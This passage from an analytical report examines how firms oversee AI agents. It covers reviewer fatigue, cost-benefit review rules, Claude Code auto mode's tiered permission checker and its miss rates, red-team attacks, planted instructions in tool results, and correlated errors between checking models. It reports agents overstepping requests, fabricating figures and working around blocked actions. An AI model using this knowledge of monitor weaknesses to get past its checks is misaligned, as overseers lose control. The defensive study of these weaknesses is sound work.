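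The closest measurements of approval delays come from code review. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

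The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Under the queue formula, a company in this position must accept longer waits, shorter reviews or fewer reviews, and this company ended up with some of each.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
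| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers handled nearly all of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled.

Waits also grew. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to completion. For pull requests that received written comments from a person, that threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure fell mainly because more changes bypassed careful review. These times include some programming time, so they overstate the wait for a reviewer.

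Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones may have been harder in ways the data don't show. He et al. also cite earlier studies in which agents' changes were completed faster than people's, so whether AI-written changes take more or less time probably depends on how a project reviews them.

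The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. There could still be hidden faults, and because more changes are going in, a steady share means more reversals.

This was only one company, and it pushed AI unusually hard, but others report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public projects. Its counts imply that a person left a recorded review on only about 16% of them, though some people may have looked without leaving a comment.

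*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in AI research projects reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it.

### A model of limited attention

Emre Turan, an independent researcher, modelled the cost in attention in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program scores the risk of each action that a coding agent proposes. It lets actions below a threshold run and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C items and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at item n is

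max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to item 25, half of them at item 50, and one in five from item 65 on. Escalating too many actions tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones, but escalating too few lets dangerous ones run without review. The table compares the safest threshold with escalating everything.

| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
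|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation on 125 actions that Turan chose for their difficulty and labelled alone. Turan assumed the decline rather than fitting it to human data. No people took part in the rest of the study either. A language model played all three reviewers, whose agreement on which actions are risky was 0.52.

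These numbers don't apply to ordinary work. Of the 125 actions, 83 count as dangerous because they needed approval or should have been blocked. Even if a program escalated exactly those 83, about 37% of them would get through when C is 25, because the reviewer would tire long before the end. The model also leaves out breaks. If reviewers recovered fully after a rest, they would catch everything in five sessions of 25 actions, and escalating every action would be the safest policy.

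The assumption that reviewers start out perfect is also too generous. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session and missed more later, which supports only the assumption of a decline. Still, it is plausible that a review that seems harmless may make later reviews worse, as the model implies, and a firm can test this for itself.

### When is a review worth its cost?

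A firm should review an item if

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the review + cost of the delay.

In the payment case, the loss is 36,000 euros. Suppose the reading agent misreads 5% of limits. A review then saves 1,620 euros on average if the clerk catches 90% of misreadings, and 180 euros if the clerk catches 10%. Three minutes of the clerk's time cost 2 euros. If a short delay costs another 10 euros, the review is worthwhile even at the 10% catch rate.

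A discount that expires over the weekend can change whether the firm should wait for the clerk. Suppose that on a Friday evening the supplier offers 2% off for payment before Monday, worth 960 euros on the correct sum. Waiting then costs 962 euros in total. The firm should still wait if the clerk catches 90% of errors, but it would do better to pay immediately if the clerk catches only 10%. The break-even catch rate is 53%. The earlier test, in which the clerk caught 30 of 50 planted errors, is too small to show that the true rate is above 53%, so the firm couldn't be sure that waiting is better. Finding another reviewer before Monday might be cheaper than either choice.

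The loss should be the amount the firm expects not to recover. If it could recover nine tenths of an overpayment, the loss would be 3,600 euros. A review with a 90% catch rate would then be worth 162 euros, enough to justify an ordinary day's wait but not a lost discount. The cost of stopping correct payments belongs on the right-hand side.

The rule can mislead if the firm applies it to each item separately. Suppose a clerk already reviews 100 payments, each with the 5% risk of losing 36,000 euros, and the firm considers adding 50 small payments, each with a 5% risk of losing 500 euros. With a 90% catch rate, each extra review is worth 22.50 euros and costs 12, so reviewing all 50 seems to save the firm 525 euros. But if the extra work lowers the clerk's catch rate on the large payments by just one percentage point, the firm loses 1,800 euros. Applying the rule item by item also misses the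 delay that each extra request causes for those behind it.

### How much work has to go to a person?

The share of work that needs review depends partly on whether the firm can tell which outputs are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this for the company Scale AI, using 16 agent systems and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assumed that a clinician would review the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

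share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × success rate of reviewers.

Each threshold was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. An arrangement passed only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

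A difference of this size can greatly affect how long cases wait for review. Suppose 50 cases arrive each hour and one reviewer needs three minutes for each review. GPT-5.4 would send 19.6 cases an hour to the reviewer, and the average time to a decision would be two and a half hours. With Sonnet 5, which would send 14.8, the average would be under 12 minutes.

The ten-point gap is less reliable than it looks, because an agent that uses only a few confidence values allows only a few possible thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets. For all 16 systems, stated confidence was only a modest guide to whether a verdict was right. Given one right and one wrong verdict from the same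 system, the right one had the higher confidence 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% by chance.

No clinicians reviewed cases in this study, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would settle 90% of them correctly. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still have passed if reviewers had settled only 67.7% correctly, and GPT-5.4's if they had settled 80.5%. These rates include cases where the agent was already right, so they are easier to reach than correcting the same share of the agent's errors. If each agent's accuracy was the same in both halves, reviewers who never changed a right verdict to a wrong one would have had to correct roughly 40% to 45% of the wrong verdicts. In the earlier experiments, people checking an agent's code or answers caught about 39% to 65% of errors, so the 90% assumption is optimistic, but the 76% target may be achievable.

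In practice, many teams keep agents under close supervision. Of 60 teams that answered Pan and colleagues' question on the subject, 68% said their agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5. A task of 100 steps with a stop after every ten would need about ten interventions, so two such tasks an hour would fully occupy a reviewer who can handle 20 requests. Most teams avoid this by giving their agents short, fixed sequences of work. (The finding that 74% of deployed systems rely mainly on human evaluation comes from the same survey, but only 31 teams answered that question.)

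The survey ran from July to October 2025, and practice may have changed. Anthropic reports that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Its staff are experienced users of the company's own product, so other firms may not see the same change.

### Four ways to lower the cost

A firm can review items in batches, review only a sample, review plans instead of actions, or let agents continue with work they can undo. The table applies each option to 100 payments, 5 of which have misread limits. It assumes the clerk catches 90% of the misreadings they see and takes three minutes for each separate review.

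| Method | Clerk's time | Wrong limits stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Review each payment | 300 minutes | 4.5 |
| Review in batches of five under the same contract | 140 minutes | 4.5, if attention holds |
| Review a random 10% | 30 minutes | 0.45 |
| Review one plan for all the payments | 3 minutes | 0 |
| Review each payment while the agents do other work | 300 minutes | 4.5 |

Batching saves time when items share evidence. If the clerk spends two of the three minutes opening the contract and finding the clause, five payments under that contract take 7 minutes together instead of 15. But the first payment has to wait for the fifth, and a clerk who misreads the clause will approve or reject all five wrongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing five file changes together instead of asking five times. That reduces interruptions, but if there is a single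 approve button, one careless click approves all five changes.

Sampling reduces the clerk's work most predictably, but it leaves everything outside the sample unchecked. If the clerk checks a random 10% of payments and catches 90% of the errors in them, only 9% of all errors are stopped. Sampling is more useful for measuring how well the agents work, though that also takes time. If 1% of payments are wrong, a firm has to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

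At two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, experts review every output that a model judge marks as doubtful, along with a random sample of the outputs it rates highly. The sample shows how often the judge is wrong about the outputs it rates highly.

Reviewing a plan requires one decision instead of many, and people may take it more seriously, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. But plan review happens too early to catch a misread clause. Of the 95 faults Wang and colleagues traced, 37 arose during setup or planning, so even a perfect plan review would have missed at least 58.

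Letting the agents continue while the clerk decides saves their waiting time but none of the clerk's attention. If a decision takes 30 minutes and the clerk rejects 5% of requests, the agents waste an average of 1.5 minutes of work per request instead of waiting 30. This holds only if they can undo the rejected work completely. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment, as described earlier.

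The firm therefore has to decide carefully what counts as reversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending an email among the actions an agent may take immediately, on the grounds that the user can undo them. A draft is easy to delete, but once the supplier has read that 84,000 euros are on their way, the firm can only send a correction.

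## When can an automated check screen for the human reviewer or replace one?

A firm can also save a clerk's time by letting software decide the easy cases. In tiered review, fixed rules allow harmless actions, an automated check assesses the rest, and a person reviews any that the check can't decide. In the payment chain, a rule would let agents open the contract, an automated check would assess the transfer, and the clerk would receive only the transfers that the check couldn't decide.

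Fixed rules, like the payment thresholds described earlier, can also stop an action or send it straight to a person. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), such rules typically check one action at a time and carry over at most a warning from earlier in the session, so they can miss a large payment that an agent splits into small ones.

### How Claude Code's permission check works

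Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, describes a tiered system in unusual detail. In auto mode, software decides in the user's place whether Claude Code may carry out an action. The launch version had three tiers:

- Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends very broad user rules, such as one that allows any Python command.
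- Another rule allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review these later through version control.
- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and the start of new agents.

The model first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If the first answer is to block, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before giving a final answer. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

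| Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through roughly one in nine of the overreaching actions that the fast stage had stopped. The 17% miss rate is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

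In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. In the payment chain, a model might similarly read "settle the supplier's account" as permission for a transfer of any size.

Even a check with a false alarm rate of 0.4% can produce mostly false alarms when few actions overstep the request. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 overstep. At Anthropic's rates, the check would stop 83 of those 100 and about 400 harmless actions. A clerk who spent three minutes on each false alarm would need 20 hours to review them all. Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning the blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

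### Which actions reach a person?

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops an agent from repeatedly trying different ways to reach a result the user wouldn't want. If no user was present, the March version ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working but can't carry out the blocked action.

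Only blocks trigger this return to a person. If the model wrongly allows an action, the action runs at once and nobody is asked. A firm that wants a person to approve every bank transfer therefore has to require it in a fixed rule. Claude Code supports such rules, and they still prompt a person for approval in auto mode.

The rules that let actions through can also miss harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that deliberately left the user's permission unclear. The paper counts 81.0% of the 253 actions that changed something as misses, largely because file edits bypassed the model. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the requests were meant to be difficult, but it shows that the model alone can have a much lower miss rate than the whole system.

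*NEXUS* (2026) describes a system that can ask a person about a single doubtful action. The system uses nine fixed rules to detect danger, then a risk score to help choose among four responses, including blocking the action and asking for confirmation. The score raised the share of correct responses by 27.3 percentage points, but the system still chose correctly in only 64.1% of 128 artificial cases. It was much better at detecting danger.

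### What should the checker read?

Auto mode's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could talk the checker into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user had already approved the action. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages and files, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

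Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool results made the checker worse at spotting overreach. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic concedes that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. The checker would have the same problem with the payment. If the user asks the agents to pay the contract maximum and the paying agent proposes 84,000 euros, the checker has no contract to compare this with, so it can't catch an invented amount, which is the error a citation rule targets.

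A checker can see the evidence, such as clause 7.2, without seeing the drafting agent's explanations, such as its memo arguing for the payment. Software can supply evidence without passing on a whole document. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself looks for unsaved work and reports the result to the checker. Developers can also attach a note to a tool result for the checker to read. A firm could use such a note to supply the limit recorded in its finance system, provided that no agent can edit it.

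Sometimes a program can make the comparison without a model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a program to recalculate agents' reported totals from the tool results the agents had received. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 cases, while a monitor that needed calibration caught 54% with a false alarm rate of 17%. The program's catch rate rose to 96% when it also tested whether the agent had made every required tool call. It caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked. The program can only test figures that it can recalculate, and it would accept 84,000 if the software that read the scan had made the mistake.

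An automated checker, like a human reviewer, may see a command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated environment and shows a model what it did. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

In 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per system, and their version of auto mode used an OpenAI model as the checker, so Anthropic's own version may perform differently. The method also requires actions that software can undo. A firm could try the transfer on a copy of its accounts, but this would show only that 84,000 euros would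 leave, not that the contract allows 48,000.

### Checks at both ends of a handoff

When Claude Code's main agent delegates work to another agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's request, so any task looks authorised to the second agent. The checker therefore examines the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. If the user asked for a payment to be prepared and the main agent delegates sending it, the checker can catch the difference then.

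The checker runs again when the second agent returns its work, because instructions planted in a file or web page may have hijacked that agent. It reviews everything the agent did and, according to the current documentation, the agent's final report. If it finds a problem, it adds a warning to the report but still delivers it. The current version also checks each action as the agent works and reviews messages that agents send one another.

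These checks look for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, so they would probably pass an honest mistake, such as a reading agent opening the right contract but reporting the wrong limit. The warning also leaves the decision to the agent that receives the report. When Xie and colleagues' system checked messages but no longer held them back, it protected almost no runs. A payment chain should therefore hold a doubtful report until someone or something has checked it against the source.

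### From optional feature to default

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on these plans the following week. According to the current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, while runs without a user present start in manual mode.

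Before the August change, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the checker with artificial examples, and Anthropic improved it in response. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Auto mode did much better than the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment, but the March article says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses it for all his coding. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he approves each review before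 it goes out.

### When may one model overrule another?

A checker that can change an agent's work can also make it worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) compared two rules for a reviewing model. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation replaces the original proposal. Under an evidence gate, it does so only if the reviewer shows that the proposal breaks a binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks this evidence against the task data. In the payment chain, the evidence gate would let a reviewer use clause 7.2 to lower 84,000 euros to 48,000, but not raise a correct payment to 84,000.

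Ali tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on 96 policy choices. For each choice, the model had to pick the best of seven options without breaking a limit that protected one group. With broad override, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate necessarily prevented this, because it allows overrides only when a proposal breaks a rule, and a correct proposal breaks none. But it also blocks improvements to proposals that obey the rules but aren't the best option. In this test it blocked two such improvements by Qwen and six by Mistral, but it blocked many more in a second test about choosing public projects.

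Whether the gate helps overall therefore depends on the proposals. Let *c*, *v* and *u* be the shares of proposals that are correct, that break a rule, and that obey the rules but aren't the best. Let *C*, *V* and *U* be the gate's effects on the success rate in these groups, compared with broad override. The overall effect is

cC + vV + uU.

In the public-project test with Mistral, the gate raised the success rate by 40.6 percentage points when the proposal was correct, lowered it by 87.5 points when the proposal obeyed the rules but wasn't the best, and had no effect for the remaining group. If 90% of proposals are correct and each other group makes up 5%, the gate raises the overall success rate by 32.2 points. If half are correct and 45% obey the rules but aren't the best, it lowers the rate by 19.1 points. An evidence gate is therefore most useful when the upstream agent is usually right.

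When the models wrote their own proposals for the policy choices, the gate raised Qwen's success rate by 6.3 points compared with broad override (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.5). Mistral's success rate was 2.1 points lower with the gate, but the interval runs from −8.3 to 4.2, so the gate may have either raised or lowered it.

Ali also let the reviewers choose whether to keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it. Qwen then kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the rule. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Neither model escalated any case in 288 reviews, so a firm can't assume that a reviewing model will escalate to a person when it should. Larger models may behave differently.

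A fuller audit record did not reliably help either. When reviewers also had to record how well their recommended option scored for all groups combined, Qwen's correct answers under broad override fell from 23 to 17 out of 288. Mistral's rose from 24 to 34, but the share of its results that followed the rule fell from 99.0% to 94.4%.

### What happens when models revise their answers?

In June, Sakib and Das (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions independently, then each read the other's reasoning and gave a revised answer. The table counts the wrong answers that revision corrected and the right answers that it made wrong. The number of questions is inferred from the paper's percentages.

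| Subject | Questions | Phi-3 corrected | Phi-3 spoiled | Gemma-2 corrected | Gemma-2 spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 58 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 110 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Networking | 98 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Phi-3, the weaker model, improved the most. Gemma-2 corrected 14 answers but made 10 correct ones wrong, which cancelled more than two thirds of its gains. A third model, Llama 3.2, then chose a final answer from the revised ones. In networking, its choices were correct 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Gemma-2 alone.

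Sakib and Das propose using differences between two models' reasoning as a warning sign, but they don't report how well this detects errors. Despite its title, their study doesn't test a monitor that watches agents at work, and the models it uses are old and small by current standards. The result still shows why a firm should count spoiled answers separately, since overall accuracy can hide them.

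### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Auto mode uses one Claude model to check the actions of another, so the two may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, compared with about 13% by chance.

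Models from the same company or with the same basic design more often gave the same wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grades were too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

More recent work finds similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not reliably pick it out. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared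 with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Choosing a different kind of model may help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models and used a compression program to measure how many patterns their writing shared. They then scored how much pairs of models made the same mistakes, from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). Pairs that shared the most patterns scored 0.167, and pairs that shared the fewest scored 0.086, which is still above chance.

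These figures don't give a checker's catch rate, because most of them compare models' answers and some count only cases where both models are wrong. A hypothetical example shows how shared errors affect that rate. An agent misreads 50 limits in 1,000 contracts, and a checking model also reads every contract and raises an alarm if its figure differs from the agent's. If the checker's errors are just as common but unrelated to the agent's, it will misread only two or three of those 50 limits. If both models have trouble reading the same scans, the checker might misread 20 of them and produce the same wrong number as the agent in 12. It would miss those 12 errors and catch the other 38, or 76%.

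A second model is a weak safeguard if it reads the same blurred scan of a contract as the first model, and a weaker one if it reads only the first model's report. A typed copy of the contract would probably help more than another company's model.

### Dividing the work between software and people

Automated checks suit errors that software can find by checking against a reliable record. A person is needed when the record is unclear or incomplete, when it conflicts with another, or when the decision depends on something the firm hasn't written down. The table applies this to the payment chain.

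| Possible error | Who should check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The amount differs from a limit in the finance system | Program | It only has to compare two numbers |
| The remaining budget is wrong | Program | It can repeat the calculation |
| An agent starts a task that the user didn't request | Model, then a person if permission is unclear | The request and the action may use different words |
| The digits in clause 7.2 are blurred | Person with access to the original contract | Several models may misread the same image |
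| An email seems to change the contract | Person with authority over the contract | Someone has to decide whether the email is binding |
| The supplier delivered faulty goods | Person who knows about the delivery | The fault may not appear in any file |
| A large transfer could go to the wrong account | Program and person | The firm may be unable to recover the money |

A person who reviews only flagged payments can overrule correct warnings as well as false ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and a check catches 90% of these while flagging 5% of correct payments. A clerk then reviews about 93 payments instead of 1,000. Nearly half of them are wrong, which should help the clerk stay alert. But Yan's participants approved almost half of the excessive actions even after a model had filtered out most of the harmless ones. If the clerk rejects 80% of the 45 wrong payments, the firm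 stops 36. If it blocked every flagged payment automatically, it would stop all 45, but it would also block about 48 correct payments.

A version of Ali's evidence gate might reduce this loss. If the automated check flagged a payment as above the limit, the clerk would have to identify the clause or amendment that allows it before releasing the payment. No study here has tested this rule on people, and it wouldn't help with the five wrong payments that the check never flagged. The clerk should therefore read the contract for large transfers that the firm can't reverse, even when the check has found nothing wrong.
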